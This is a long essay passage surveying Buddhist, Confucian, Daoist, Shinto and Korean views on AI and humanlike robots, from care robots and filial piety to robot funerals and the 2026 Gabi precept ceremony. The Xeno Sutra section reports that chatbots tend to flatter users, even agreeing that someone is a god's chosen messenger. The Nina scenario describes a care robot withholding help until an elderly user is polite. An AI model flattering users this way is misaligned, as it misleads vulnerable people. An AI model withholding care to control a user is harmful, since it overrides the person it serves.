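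Buddhists have a further reason to worry about addictive apps. Karma depends on intention, and Buddhists change their intentions partly by training attention, for example in meditation. Someone who can no longer direct their attention has lost the means of becoming free, even if they are safe and content. In an earlier article, Hershock (2020) called this process a "colonization of consciousness" and warned that smart services were displacing intelligent human practices.

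Sangpo illustrates the displacement with the example of a man who sends a robot to the gym in his place. The man may get an excellent score for the weights the robot lifts, but his own muscles will waste away. Sangpo thinks emotional and cognitive growth work the same way. He accepts that AI can supply information, but says that "information is not happiness" and that compassion comes only with practice.

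Hershock describes a plausible mechanism but doesn't measure how much freedom of attention people have lost. His argument is also mostly about a business model, so it applies to a video feed with no face or voice but not to a humanlike robot that wasn't designed to hold people's attention. Karunanayaka makes the connection to humanlike speech, arguing that users may respond to a chatbot's words as if a speaker had meant them, even when they know no conscious mind is there. He classes this as a distortion of perception, which can encourage what Buddhists call unwise attention and affect moral decisions.

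Hershock wants to redesign AI so that it supports human practices instead of replacing them, and promotes concentration over distraction. Some Buddhists prefer to avoid AI. In Digital Orientalist's *Buddhism and AI* (2026), a Buddhist monk and scholar says he has moved to "active rejection", two years after writing about using generative models for historical research.

### What AI would be for

*Artificial intelligence in Buddhist perspective* (Promta and Himma, 2008) asks whether there is any legitimate purpose for creating AI. Promta and Himma acknowledged that Buddhism does not discuss AI explicitly, and considered their paper the first to clarify the Buddhist position. The most natural Buddhist answer is probably that intelligence is valuable only for what it is used for. By this standard, helping to relieve suffering is a legitimate purpose for a machine, but building a mind just to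 show that one can is not. The standard also raises Kharif's question of why a useful machine needs a human shape.

The Thai philosopher Hongladarom sets a higher standard in *The Ethics of AI and Robotics* (2020), arguing that guidelines for AI must combine technical with ethical excellence, an ideal he calls "machine enlightenment". A machine that met it would be committed to relieving the suffering of all beings and would embody the realisation that everything is interdependent. This is a demanding but intelligible standard for designers, though the doubts about feeling and intention apply if it is meant to describe a machine's inner state. *AI and East Asian Philosophical and Religious Traditions* (2024) reports Paul Andrew Powell's view that technology may produce a self-aware machine but that such a being could not become enlightened, because enlightenment requires seeing through the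 self and massive computing power may get in the way. That is a good reason to doubt that more computing is enough, but Powell would still need to explain why a sentient machine could not learn to see through the self as people do.

Thomas Doctor, a scholar of Buddhism in Kathmandu, thinks the idea of non-self could allow friendlier relations with machines. In *True Love for the Artificial?*, Doctor (2020) notes that Buddhists developed their practices without assuming real selves, yet concluded that people should care for everyone. If care for people never depended on their having selves, a machine's lack of a self is no reason to deny it care.

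In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022) base a theory of intelligence on care, which they define as concern for relieving stress. Stress is roughly the gap between how things are and how they should be for a given system. They call the range of goals a system can pursue across space and time its cognitive light cone, and argue that intelligence grows with this range. A simple organism works on conditions close to its own body, while a person can worry about strangers and future generations. A bodhisattva's concern extends furthest, because a bodhisattva vows to attain awakening for the sake of all sentient life. Doctor and colleagues propose this vow as a practical design principle for AI. They also argue that people's duties to new kinds of beings should not depend on what those beings are made of or whether somebody designed them.

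The theory explains well why a machine built to reduce its own stress would be limited, but it is less clear that a wider range of goals makes a system kinder. A company that tracks the anxieties of a billion people has a very wide range, and it may use what it learns to sell them things. The bodhisattva's vow excludes this because of its content, not its range, and engineers would have to instil that content separately.

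### The Xeno Sutra

*The Xeno Sutra* (Shanahan, Das and Thurman, 2025) examines whether a "sacred" text written by AI could have meaning and value for Buddhists. In April 2025, Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher who works part-time for Google, had a 29-turn conversation of about 13,700 words with OpenAI's ChatGPT o3. He began with philosophical theories of consciousness, then invited the model to play "the being it wants to become" and to imagine meeting Maitreya, the future Buddha. Finally, he asked it to recite a sutra, or Buddhist scripture, of such "alien beauty" that no living human could fully grasp it. He generated four answers, and the paper discusses the one that was selected for its striking imagery and apparent depth.

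The chosen text's twelve verses mix Buddhist and Hindu ideas with physics and computing. Shanahan and colleagues read it as a poetic treatment of emptiness, the teaching that nothing exists independently of other things. They think it also describes a language model's training. They searched the internet for the text's unusual phrases and mostly found nothing, which suggests that the model didn't simply copy them.

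They conclude that people can find meaning and value in such a text, though they make no claim about where these come from. They say it is not a sutra in any traditional sense, but they think Buddhism can adapt to such writing, because many accepted sutras clearly date from after the Buddha's time and Tibetans have a tradition of newly revealed teachings. Their attitude is much more relaxed than that of Sikhs who fear imitations of the Guru Granth Sahib.

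They compare this use of AI to a potent mind-altering drug. They recommend studying one good text rather than consuming many, since a user can generate hundreds of sutras by pressing a button. They also warn that chatbots tend to please users, so a chatbot may agree with a person who wants to be the chosen messenger of a god. Their remedy is regular "reality checks" with friends, family or human teachers.

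The experiment supports a fairly modest conclusion. Shanahan's prompt asked for something beyond human understanding, so obscure lines could count as success. Robert Thurman, one of his co-authors, is a distinguished scholar of Tibetan Buddhism who could find connections that an ordinary reader would miss. Without a comparison, such as a similar commentary on a deliberately meaningless poem, it is hard to tell how much of the depth the commentators supplied. A stricter Buddhist might also object to the opening words, "Thus have I heard", which traditionally mark a sutra as a report of the Buddha's teaching.

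### Dignity and the rarity of a human birth

Non-self removes one basis for dignity, a permanent inner essence that humans have and machines lack, but it doesn't remove dignity altogether. Sangpo explains that Buddhists distinguish ultimate truth, in which nothing has a fixed existence of its own, from the conventional truth by which people live. Patients, fathers and daughters still exist in the conventional sense, so a nurse who humiliates a patient can't excuse herself by citing the five aggregates. Sangpo bases compassion on equality, since everyone wants happiness and has the potential for awakening.

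Buddhists also have a reason to value human life that doesn't depend on an essence. In an early discourse, the Buddha imagines a vast ocean where a yoke with a single hole drifts on the water and a blind turtle surfaces once every hundred years. He suggests that being born human is about as rare as the turtle happening to put its neck through the hole. Teachers usually explain that such a birth is precious because it brings an opportunity to seek liberation. Gods are too comfortable to seek it and animals can't understand the teaching, but humans suffer enough to want freedom and can do something about it.

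This argument supports different objections from those based on dignity, so it does not quite replace dignity. It does not count against a government declaring a robot a person, because that would take no opportunity away from anyone. If a machine could practise the Buddha's teaching, its birth might be precious too. A feed that absorbs ten years of somebody's life, however, wastes a chance that may not return for a very long time, which gives Hershock's complaint much of its force. The argument also applies to the son who buys a robot to wash his father. A Buddhist could ask what the son does with the hours he saves, and whether he has given up one of his best chances to practise compassion.

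Shanahan and colleagues ask whether AI is an affront to human dignity, and are cautiously optimistic that it need not be. They suggest that because human culture, like everything else, is impermanent, people may find it liberating to accept that it will change. This may console people for losses they cannot prevent, but it is a poor reason to accept avoidable ones, since the Buddha also considered human life impermanent and still forbade killing.

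## Confucian and Daoist views on human relationships and artifice

The classical Chinese passage that comes closest to condemning humanlike machines is about wooden figures for tombs. It appears in *Liang Hui Wang I*, the opening chapter of the *Mencius*, which records the conversations of the Confucian philosopher Mencius. Eno (2016), in *Mencius*, estimates that Mencius lived from about 380 to 300 BCE, when the Chinese states were constantly at war, and says he spent his later years looking for a ruler who would govern as Confucius had advised.

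### The first maker of burial figures

When King Hui of Liang asks Mencius for instruction, Mencius gets him to agree that killing a man with a stick is no different from killing him with a sword or with bad government. Mencius points out that the king has fat meat in his kitchen and fat horses in his stables while his people look hungry and some have died of famine in the wilds. He adds that Confucius wished childlessness on whoever first made figures to bury with the dead, a terrible curse in a society where the dead relied on their descendants for offerings. Mencius explains that the man had "made the semblances of men, and used them for that purpose". By this reasoning, a king who lets real people starve deserves worse.

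The *Book of Rites*, another Confucian classic, gives a fuller reason. Mourners traditionally buried clay carriages and straw figures with the dead. In Legge's translation, in *Text of Confucianism Part 01*, Confucius approves of the straw figures but says that making a wooden "automaton" is not benevolent, because it might lead to the use of living people. The wooden figure was much more lifelike than the straw ones. Zheng Xuan, a commentator of the second century CE, explained that it had a face and a mechanism that made it move. If he was right, Confucius was condemning a humanlike machine, though a crude one.

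This argument is weak as a prediction about burials. Archaeologists have found large numbers of human victims in royal tombs built several centuries before Confucius. Figures seem to have replaced these victims in many places, so the inventor whom Confucius cursed may have saved lives.

The argument works better as a claim about character. Later in the same chapter, King Xuan of Qi sees a frightened ox being led to sacrifice, cannot bear the sight, and orders his men to kill a sheep instead. His subjects think he is being stingy, but Mencius defends him because he had seen the ox and not the sheep. If compassion depends this much on what people see and hear, someone might dull it by bullying a machine that looks and sounds like a person, even while knowing it is a machine. Neither classic gives evidence that this happens, and many people who beheaded toy soldiers as children became gentle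 adults. The story also supports a different complaint. Mencius goes on to scold the king because his kindness reaches animals but not his own people, and he would presumably say the same to a manager who is courteous to a chatbot and cruel to the staff.

Confucius objected to making a likeness of a person and then using it, whereas the Islamic objection is to imitating God's creation, which is wrong even if the figure is never used. Confucius therefore had less reason to object to a portrait statue. His reasoning also extends more easily to a chatbot, because it concerns how using a likeness affects the user.

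### Ren, li and the sprouts of virtue

When Confucius condemns the making of the wooden figure, the word Legge translates as "benevolent" is *ren*, or humaneness. Confucius never settled on one definition. *Confucian Robotic Ethics* (Liu, 2023) collects several of his answers, including that *ren* is loving people and that it is restraining oneself to act in accordance with *li*. Confucius thought his best student could sustain *ren* for three months and the others for a month at most.

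Li means the rites and manners through which people practise humaneness, from funerals to the way they greet a neighbour. *Confucian Robot Ethics* (Zhu, Williams and Wen, 2019) describes people learning li by observing how others behave, reflecting on whether that behaviour is proper, and trying it themselves. A father, for example, learns to be a good father from dealing with his daughter, not from reading books.

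Mencius thought people could learn this because they are born with the beginnings of virtue, which he called sprouts. His evidence was that anyone who suddenly saw a small child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, without stopping to think about a reward. This kind of compassion grows into humaneness, shame into righteousness, deference into propriety, and the sense of right and wrong into wisdom. *The Heart of Deference* finds it easy to accept that humaneness grows from compassion and stranger that righteousness grows from shame, but it explains the latter with another passage, in which a person who would be ashamed to break into a house can extend that shame to less obvious wrongs.

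Dignity therefore has an inborn part and a cultivated part. Everyone has the sprouts, and Mencius called the virtues that grow from them the nobility of Heaven, which he ranked above any title a king could confer. But people have to cultivate the sprouts, and some do this much better than others. Zhu and colleagues stress the cultivated part, writing that the effort to become good defines a person. Taken alone, this would be harsh on a man with advanced dementia, who can no longer make the effort. The duty of children to their parents protects him better, because it doesn't depend on his abilities.

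Confucians who emphasise different parts of the tradition also disagree about machines. Liu says that robots cannot have the innate sprouts of virtue. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong, whom Zhu and colleagues quote, says that people have to achieve personhood, and that robots could therefore count as persons if they took on morally relevant roles and duties. Wong's view seems to overlook Mencius's claim that people achieve virtue by growing something they already have. A robot might perform a role flawlessly and still lack anything that could grow into virtue.

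### Feeding parents and revering them

The Confucian objection to care robots comes mainly from *Analects* 2.7, in which a student asks about filial piety, the devotion that children owe their parents. Confucius complains that people now take it to mean feeding their parents. He replies that people feed their dogs and horses too, and asks what the difference is without reverence.

Confucius said that people feed their animals too, so children owe their parents reverence as well as physical care. A robot can feed, lift and wash an old man, but the reverence has to come from his son. If the son leaves everything to the robot, his father is cared for without being revered. This objection would hold even if a robot could one day feel reverence, because the duty to revere the father belongs to his son.

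Mencius contrasts two sons who served their fathers meat and wine. Zengzi, a disciple of Confucius, always asked his father who should have the leftovers, and if his father asked whether there were any, he said yes. When Zengzi grew old, his own son didn't ask about the leftovers, and said there were none so that he could serve them again. Mencius said that Zengzi's son had fed only his father's mouth and body, whereas Zengzi had looked after his father's wishes. An engineer could easily program a robot to ask about leftovers, but it would lack the concern for the answer that made Zengzi's question matter.

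Some Chinese scholars are more optimistic. Sun and Li (2025) match three levels of robot care (shallow, deep and good) to supporting, pleasing and respecting one's parents. They also warn that robots may treat old people as objects and offer them an illusory emotional bond. *Realization and Limitation of Filial Piety by Robot Nursing* (2023) uses a similar scheme and finds that robots can in theory help with all three of its aspects of filial piety. They can only help, because respect is the attitude with which a son supports and pleases his parents, and a more advanced robot could not supply it.

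The best reply to the objection is that a robot that takes over tasks such as lifting a parent out of the bath can leave children with more time and patience for reverence. Elder (2023), in *What Confucian Ethics Can Teach Us About Designing Caregiving Robots for Geriatric Patients*, supports this with the story of Shun, a legendary king whose parents treated him appallingly. He married without asking them, because they would have refused and he would have become bitter towards them. Elder concludes that children may protect themselves in order to go on loving their parents, and that a robot can give them the respite they need.

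Elder also uses a scenario that the researchers Draper and Sorell put to focus groups. Nina, aged 70, has become rude since her stroke, and her daughter dreads visiting. Her robot won't help until she says please. Many participants, especially the older ones, thought a robot should not control her. Draper and Sorell defended the robot because good manners would help Nina return to society. Elder defends it because it protects Nina's bond with her daughter, which matters even if Nina is dying and will never return to society. Confucians also expect children to gently correct their parents, and Elder thinks a robot can sometimes do this with less damage to the relationship.

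The argument for respite is stronger than the one for correction. Confucius wanted a child to speak softly and remain reverent even when the parent took no notice, whereas a machine that withholds help until an old woman says please treats her more like a dog being trained.

Even the argument for respite depends on how children use the time. *Too Perfect to Be Like a Human?* raises the possibility that emotional care robots will weaken families' sense of responsibility. Respondents in *The role of cultural values and norms in the adoption and implementation of foreign innovations in health service delivery in China* said that in some regions, such as Chaoshan in the south, people find it unacceptable to let anyone outside the family care for their parents. One explained that attending a day centre suggests that an old person's children are neglecting their duty. These interviews were about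 care services, not robots. A robot at home might escape the stigma because no outsider takes over, which could make it easier for a son to stop visiting without his neighbours noticing.

### Rites instead of rights

The business ethicists Tae Wan Kim and Alan Strudler use Confucian ideas to argue that robots should have rites, not rights. They define a rite as a sequence of acts, usually by more than one participant, through which the participants recognise the value of what they are doing together and take a stance towards each other. A handshake is a small example. Participants have duties based on their roles, as basketball players do. A guard who fails to pass to an unmarked teammate lets the team down but does not violate any right of the teammate's.

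Kim and Strudler apply this to Atlas, a humanoid robot whose makers kicked it and hit it with a hockey stick to test its balance. Kicking it may be fine in a test, because the test serves the team's purpose, but kicking it for fun is wrong because it corrupts the person who does it. They prefer this explanation to robot rights because rights set people and machines against each other.

Kim and Strudler's proposal depends on whether a being without feelings can take part in a rite. They admit that current robots lack the necessary mental and emotional capacities. A functionalist, who defines mental states by what they do, would accept a future robot as a participant if it responded and reasoned as people do. For those who reject functionalism, Kim and Strudler point out that Japanese people treat mountains as sacred without thinking them conscious. They add that people who build robots in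 their own image and then treat them with contempt degrade themselves.

The *Analects* makes this difficult to accept. Confucius said he could not bear to watch someone perform rites without reverence or mourn without grief, and he asked what a person without humaneness could have to do with rites. He despised the "village worthy", who pleases everyone by appearing virtuous. Kim and Strudler reply that this man's fault is hypocrisy, which a robot can avoid by not pretending to have feelings. But many companion chatbots do profess affection, so they would fail by Kim and Strudler's own standard. China has drawn up rules for humanlike services of this kind.

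Much of the difficulty disappears if one distinguishes performing a rite from having a place in it. The dead receive offerings, though Confucians have long disagreed about whether they notice. Kim and Strudler mention that Confucius compared his student Zigong to a jade sacrificial vessel, which is precious because of its part in the ceremony. People handle such a vessel with care even though it feels nothing. But it doesn't perform the sacrifice, and Confucius also said that a gentleman is not a vessel. A robot could likewise be something people ought to treat with propriety, which is enough to condemn kicking it for fun, without yet being a partner with duties of its own.

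Kim and Strudler's case against rights is also riskier for people than for robots. They allow that a warehouse algorithm may have legitimate authority over workers if it is competent and committed to creating value for everyone involved. But a worker whom the algorithm drives too hard may need the kind of adversarial claim that Kim and Strudler want to avoid. They concede that the Confucian model suits families and teams and that strangers should fall back on rights, but many employees would probably count their employer as a stranger.

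### Robots with roles

Other philosophers use Confucian roles to decide how robots should behave. Liu proposes seven rules. A robot must first fulfil its assigned role. When it has other options, it must not do to people what they would most dislike. It must also be trustworthy, flexible in judging situations, humble, and respectful of its task and of the people it talks to. It must help people who ask for help to become better, and refuse to help with wrongdoing. Liu leaves out filial piety because a robot devoted to its designer the way a child is to a parent could be very dangerous.

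She tests the rules on a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. She thinks a robot driver should divert it, but a robot passer-by should not, because it has no role in the matter. Neither should ever push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. She also thinks a self-driving car should not sacrifice its driver to save a school bus.

Putting the role first guards against a robot acting on its own plan to fix the world. But it fits poorly with Mencius's example of the child at the well, where even passers-by, who have no role in the child's care, feel alarm. A robot that saw the child crawling towards the edge could fail to act because childcare was not its job, unless the rule about flexible judgment required it to. Liu says that a role is a moral assignment as well as a social one, but the company that sells a robot chooses its role and may choose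 badly.

Zhu and colleagues want designers to judge a robot mainly by how daily contact with it shapes the user's character. They argue that a robot companion, like a Confucian friend, should make people better. Whether it should rebuke a user depends on its role and on how familiar the two are with each other. They discuss a feature that makes Amazon's Alexa respond only to polite requests, and point out that a father who ignores a rude request affects his daughter differently from a stranger who does the same.

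This approach follows Mencius more closely than Liu's does, because it concentrates on the party that has sprouts to cultivate. It also tries to resolve the worry about burial figures by designing a better figure, whereas Confucius preferred not to make one. Its weakness is that somebody must decide what counts as improvement, and for a commercial product that will usually be the manufacturer.

Chinese philosophers who write about AI are often less worried. *AI and East Asian Philosophical and Religious Traditions* reports on a 2021 collection edited by Bing Song, from a project at the Berggruen Research Center in Beijing. Contributor Roger Ames treats AI as the latest in a line of human improvements that includes writing and toolmaking, and says Confucians don't claim that humans are ontologically exceptional. Chunsong Gan sees people as parts of a larger whole but holds that moral consciousness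 separates them from other animals.

Gan's view leaves more room for an objection than Ames's does. The article goes further than either and suggests that Chinese and Korean traditions don't value people above other life. That is hard to reconcile with a story in the *Analects* in which a stable burns down and Confucius asks whether anyone was hurt but doesn't ask about the horses.

### The gardener and the well-sweep

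The best-known Daoist complaint about machines is in the twelfth chapter of the *Zhuangzi*. The book is named after the philosopher Zhuangzi, but later followers probably wrote this chapter. In it, Zigong, a student of Confucius, meets an old man who waters his garden by climbing down into a well, filling a jar and carrying it out in his arms. Zigong tells him about the well-sweep, a weighted pole that raises water so easily that he could irrigate a hundred plots in a day.

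The gardener flushes with anger, then laughs. He says his teacher taught him that people who have machines will have machine business, and that people with machine business will have machine hearts. A machine heart spoils a person's simplicity and leaves the spirit restless, and the Way, or *dao*, does not support such a person. He says he knows about the well-sweep but would be ashamed to use it.

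In the Zhuangzi's story of the well-sweep, the objection is that a person who always looks for the most output from the least effort may start to treat everything that way, including other people. The objection isn't to human likeness, since a well-sweep looks nothing like a person. But it applies with some force to a machine that takes a person's role. A man who has a chatbot write his condolence letters, for example, saves time but may come to think of grief as just more correspondence to handle.

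One objection to the gardener's position is that his jar is also a tool. He could answer that carrying a jar keeps his attention on the water and the garden. The *Zhuangzi* also praises a cook whose skill at carving oxen keeps his knife sharp for nineteen years, so tools as such can't be the problem. Zigong goes home deeply impressed by the gardener, but Confucius, at least in the usual translation, calls the man a sham follower of the ancient arts who looks after what is inside him and ignores what is outside. Confucius suggests that a truly simple person could live in the ordinary world without attracting notice, and such a person could presumably use a well-sweep without acquiring a machine heart.

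In the ninth chapter, the writer makes a more radical complaint, attacking craftsmen and Confucians together. In the translation in *Text of Confucianism Part 01*, cutting up raw materials to make vessels was "the crime of the skilful workman", and damaging the Way to promote benevolence and righteousness was the error of the sages. By this standard, a robot with Confucian manners would be wrong on both counts. Mencius would have rejected the comparison between craft and moral teaching. When a rival likened teaching morality to carving cups out of willow wood, he objected that this would mean mutilating people to make them good. He thought virtue grows from sprouts already in people, without any carving. The charge is harder to answer for a robot, since engineers have to put in its manners from outside.

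### Accepting transformation

Other Daoists see little reason to resist AI. In Song's collection, Robin Wang argues that Daoists believe change and unpredictability dominate every part of life, so a new technology shouldn't frighten them. She doesn't expect AI to rival people, who have self-awareness and a connection with the cosmos as well as information. She hopes AI will let people live closer to nature, for example by helping them understand their own health.

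Fei Gai, another contributor, starts from popular Daoism, in which people use alchemy, herbs and diet to become immortal celestial beings. She suggests that a superintelligence might add a new kind of celestial, the "Digital Celestials", whose minds live forever as data. She also warns about the effects of superintelligence on relationships and employment. The *Liezi*, a Daoist book, had already presented an artificial person, a singer made of leather and wood, as a marvel.

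Wang's argument explains why a Daoist need not panic, but it doesn't show that any particular machine is a good idea. Floods are also part of change, and people still build on high ground. Accepting what happens is different from setting out to make it happen, and the gardener's suspicion of contrivance applies to the latter.

In a story about transformation in the sixth chapter of the *Zhuangzi*, a dying man named Zilai compares nature to a smith. If the metal jumped up and insisted on becoming a famous sword, the smith would think it ill-omened, and nature would think the same of someone who had once been human and insisted on being human again. Zilai's attitude undercuts the belief that the human form must never change. It also counts against Gai's digital immortals, because a person who demands to live forever as data is also insisting on a particular form.

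## Shinto, Japan and Korea: is there an objection at all?

Japan is the standard example of a country whose religion gives no reason to object to humanlike machines. Shinto, its native religion, concerns *kami*, the gods or spirits that people associate with mountains, trees, ancestors and shrines. It has no single creator with the sole right to make life, so an engineer who builds a humanoid robot is not taking over a god's role. Makoto Nishimura, a pioneer of Japanese robotics, said in 1928 that if humans are the children of nature, artificial humans are "nature's grandchildren". *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) contrasts this remark with that of an Arab journalist who called creating robots a "God-crushing act".

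### Spirits in tools

*‘Rinri’* (Kitano 2006) gives a fuller version of the argument. It starts from the belief that natural things such as the sun and trees have spirits, which Japanese people later extended to tools. In pre-modern Japan, people often marked a tool with its owner's name and the date of its first use, when they believed its spirit came alive. Because the spirit is tied to the owner, a robot that serves one household for years would probably come to have a spirit too.

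Kitano combines this belief with *rinri*, the Japanese word for ethics, which literally means the reasonable way to keep order and harmony in human relationships. People behave well by knowing their place in those relationships. A robot gets its place through its owner, and an owner who treats it properly can expect it to behave well. On this account, a household robot is more like a new member of the home than an impostor, and people don't first have to decide whether it has a mind.

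Several practices seem to support the argument. People take worn-out tools to a temple or shrine for a ritual burning, and some take their cars to a shrine at New Year to pray for safety. In December 2005 the robot company Tmsuk took its humanoid Kiyomori to the Munakata Taisha shrine. The best-known examples are the funerals for AIBO, a robot dog that Sony stopped making in 2006. When the dogs could no longer be repaired, some owners sent them to Kofukuji, a temple east of Tokyo, where priests chanted sutras for them before technicians took them apart for spare parts.

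These practices are weaker evidence than they look. Tmsuk prayed for the robot's safety and the success of the robot industry, but a firm could also pray for a ferry's safety without thinking the ferry was alive. The dogs' funerals were Buddhist rather than Shinto. Japanese temples and shrines also hold services for broken sewing needles, and a seamstress can thank a needle without believing it is a person. The funerals do show that the owners were attached to their dogs and thought it wrong to throw them away.

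Kitano's argument could also support an objection. If ethics means keeping to one's place, a machine can be out of place, for example when it does a son's duty or a priest's. A robot has an identity only while its owner is using it, so a chatbot that serves millions of strangers would seem to have no place. Kitano also mentions that people working on government robot projects hardly ever discussed ethics, so some of the apparent acceptance may only reflect that nobody had raised the question.

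### Osaka and Indiana

MacDorman and colleagues tested whether Japanese people really are fonder of robots. They emailed random samples of academic staff at Osaka University and Indiana University, and 237 people in Japan and 479 in the United States took part. Participants answered a questionnaire about their experience of robots and whether they preferred robots or people. They also took two implicit association tests, which measure how fast people sort items that share a response key. Someone who sorts faster when robots share a key with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones presumably associates robots with unpleasantness. The first test combined silhouettes of humanoid robots and people with pleasant and unpleasant words, and the second replaced the words with silhouettes of weapons and harmless objects.

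The Japanese staff had much more experience of robots. Men in Osaka scored 11.8 on an index of reading about, watching, touching and building them, against 7.0 for men in Indiana. Both groups still preferred people. On a seven-point scale where negative numbers favour people, the men averaged −1.76 in Japan and −2.23 in the United States. This small gap disappeared in the first implicit test, where men in both countries averaged −0.40, meaning they associated humans more closely than robots with pleasant words. Both groups also associated weapons more with robots than with humans, but the Japanese men did so less strongly (0.15 against 0.23).

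This is fairly good evidence against "robot mania", at least among academics. It is weaker evidence on whether anyone objects to robots on religious grounds, because a person can dislike robots without thinking them wrong, or enjoy them and still not want one to conduct a funeral. The Japanese sample was also 95 percent male, and an implicit test may pick up associations that people have absorbed from films but don't endorse.

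In earlier interviews, Japanese robotics researchers commonly said that their country accepted robots because of Shinto animism, the belief that objects can have spirits. They attributed this belief to other Japanese people, and none of them admitted to holding it themselves.

### Who made Japan a robot kingdom?

Scholars call the supposed Japanese attitude "techno-animism". According to Kureha (2021), in *日本人とロボット* ("Japanese people and robots"), the term goes back at least to a 1983 essay by Takuji Okuno, and the idea is older. In 1973 the anthropologist Tadao Umesao told an international congress of industrial designers in Kyoto that the gods had begun to live in buildings and machines as well as in the countryside. As evidence, he said that people put New Year decorations on their cars and offered rice cakes to their telephones and televisions.

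Government and industry later found the idea useful. Šabanović (2014), in *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'*, describes the 2005 World Expo in Aichi, where over 22 million visitors could see about a hundred different robots cleaning, guarding and minding children. The economy ministry wanted "partner robots" to become a growth industry. The organisers displayed *karakuri*, mechanical dolls from the Edo period (1600–1867), at the entrance to the robot pavilion as the ancestors of modern robots. But karakuri had fallen into relative obscurity, and people revived interest in them in the 1960s partly to answer the charge that Japan's technology came from abroad. Popular pictures in the 1930s had shown robots as threatening foreign machines. Šabanović calls the result an invented tradition, a recent arrangement that its promoters present as ancient.

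In *Robot Companions*, Gygi similarly complains that his fellow anthropologists have repeated the government's branding as if it were ethnography. In one widely cited example, scholars trying to show the influence of Shinto described a robot priest at a Yokohama cemetery as wearing Shinto robes, but the magazine article they relied on was about a "Buddhist Monk Machine". Its operators told a reporter that it never forgot an anniversary and that the service was free. Factories held consecration ceremonies for new robots in the early 1980s but dropped them as robots became common. If the workers had believed that every robot had a spirit, they would have had the same reason to hold ceremonies for the later ones.

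Gygi also criticises the American anthropologist Jennifer Robertson, who wrote in 2010 that robots are "living things within the Shinto universe". He says this picture of Shinto comes from Japanese intellectuals of the 1970s to 1990s, and that little is known about early Shinto. Robertson is more persuasive on politics. In 2011 the city of Nanto gave Paro, a robot seal used in care homes, an entry in a family register that listed its Japanese developer as its father. Foreigners who have lived in Japan for decades can't have a register of their own unless they become citizens. Kureha reports that Robertson concludes Japan gives special treatment to members of the Japanese nation, whether human or robot, while Western countries give it to humans. She also links the enthusiasm for robots to a reluctance to accept immigrants.

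Paro's registration illustrates a secular version of the objection that honouring machines lowers people. A care worker from Manila could reasonably resent a city that welcomes a robot seal as family but treats her as a guest, even though the registration was presumably a publicity stunt and took no rights from immigrants.

These critics show that officials and companies promoted the idea of a robot-loving Japan, but they don't show that the underlying belief is fake. Kureha cites two surveys in which Japanese students were more likely than European or American students to say that lifeless things can have souls. Engineers also appeal to such beliefs sincerely. The designer of Mindar, the robot preacher, told the BBC that Japanese people can see a god in any object.

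### Tools that take revenge

Kureha distinguishes thinking that an object has a soul from being friendly towards it, two attitudes that writers on techno-animism usually conflate. A man who hits his television for misbehaving treats it as alive, but not as a friend. In one experiment, children abused a robot even though they saw it as humanlike.

Japanese folklore makes the same point with *tsukumogami*, tools that acquire souls after long use and may turn into monsters. In a well-known tale from the Muromachi period (1336–1573), discarded household utensils come to life and take revenge. For anyone who takes such stories seriously, a spirit in a machine is a reason for caution. The stories don't forbid making a robot with a face, but they do count against neglecting or dumping one. This fits the AIBO funerals rather well, and it means that a manufacturer that sells a companion and later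 stops repairing it shares some of the blame.

Shinto has no counterpart to the jurists who issue fatwas, so the lack of a ruling against robots is weak evidence that its priests approve. If they did object, it would most likely be over purity, which matters a great deal in Shinto ritual. That would be a reason to keep any machine, humanlike or not, from conducting a rite, but not a reason to avoid building one.

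Gygi adds a Buddhist example. Japanese priests consecrate statues in an "eye-opening" ceremony, after which worshippers treat the Buddha as really present, yet nobody expects the statue to move. In a story set in 1082, the priest Eikan is walking around an altar in worship when the statue of the Buddha Amida steps down and joins him. Eikan stops in astonishment, which would make no sense if he thought statues were generally alive. Gygi concludes that Japanese people distinguish living from lifeless things much as others do, but have elaborate techniques for bringing objects to life. A priest who thinks this way can ask whether anyone has performed the right rite for a robot, and whether anyone should.

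### Gabi takes refuge

In South Korea, Buddhists recently argued over such a rite. On 6 May 2026 the Jogye Order, the country's largest Buddhist order, held a ceremony at Jogyesa temple in Seoul for Gabi, a humanoid robot 1.3 metres tall. Gabi wore robes, and gloves that looked like human hands, but it had no face. According to Deseret News (2026), it was a Chinese Unitree G1, which costs $13,500, and somebody controlled its movements remotely. When the monks asked whether it would devote itself to Buddhism, it said it would.

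The order rewrote the five precepts, the basic promises that Buddhists make, for a machine. According to the Chinese magazine Phoenix Weekly (2026), Gabi had to respect life, obey humans, damage nothing, tell no lies and avoid overcharging. The rule against overcharging is a witty substitute for the one against intoxication. The rule to obey humans is odder, because it suits an appliance better than a disciple and the ordinary five precepts don't tell Buddhists to obey anyone. The monks also left out the traditional mark of burning incense, according to Statement's *Seoul Buddhist Temple Accepts Robot as Novice Monk* (2026).

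Critics said that the ceremony trivialised the monkhood. The Straits Times' *As South Korean Buddhism woos Gen Z, how hip is too hip?* (2026) reports that the order's spokesman, the monk Myojang, defended the robot as a tool for conveying Buddhist teachings but said the order would draw up clearer guidelines on boundaries. The critics' wording may be slightly unfair, since Buddhistdoor Global's *Humanoid Robot “Gabi” Takes Precept Vows at Buddhist Temple in South Korea* reports that Gabi became a lay practitioner, not a monk. However, the public's confusion was understandable, because the order had dressed the robot in monastic robes and given it a head that looked shaved.

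Myojang's defence is also hard to reconcile with the ceremony, because a tool can help to teach but, like the robotic arm at the Ganesha festival, can't declare anything on its own behalf. Gabi's vow was therefore a performance. Performances can be harmless, and a temple might stage one to attract visitors before the Buddha's birthday. The critics presumably worried that people who watch a machine take vows will come to see the vows as only words and gestures, when human novices may spend years learning to mean them.

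Jung (2024), in *Are Religious Machines Possible?*, describes what a machine would need for its religion to be more than a performance. Jung, who teaches at Yonsei University in Seoul, suggests that humans may have developed religious behaviour to cope with being mortal. A robot might do the same if it had a soft, easily damaged body, a drive to keep itself going, and human-level intelligence and self-awareness. Gabi does not fit this description because it has no stake in its own survival. Jung also mentions that societies might agree to keep such traits out of machines. Doing so would also rule out robots that sincerely practise Buddhism.

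Other Korean Buddhists had no complaint. A 78-year-old woman told reporters that she didn't object to anything that brought in the young, since many people her age were too ill to come to temple. The figures give this practical argument limited support. A Buddhist expo in Seoul drew a record 250,000 people in 2026, but the share of South Koreans who call themselves Buddhist stayed at 16 percent in 2025. An editorial in the Buddhist newspaper *Hyunbulnews* warned that a religion people consume only as a "good image" may be a passing trend.

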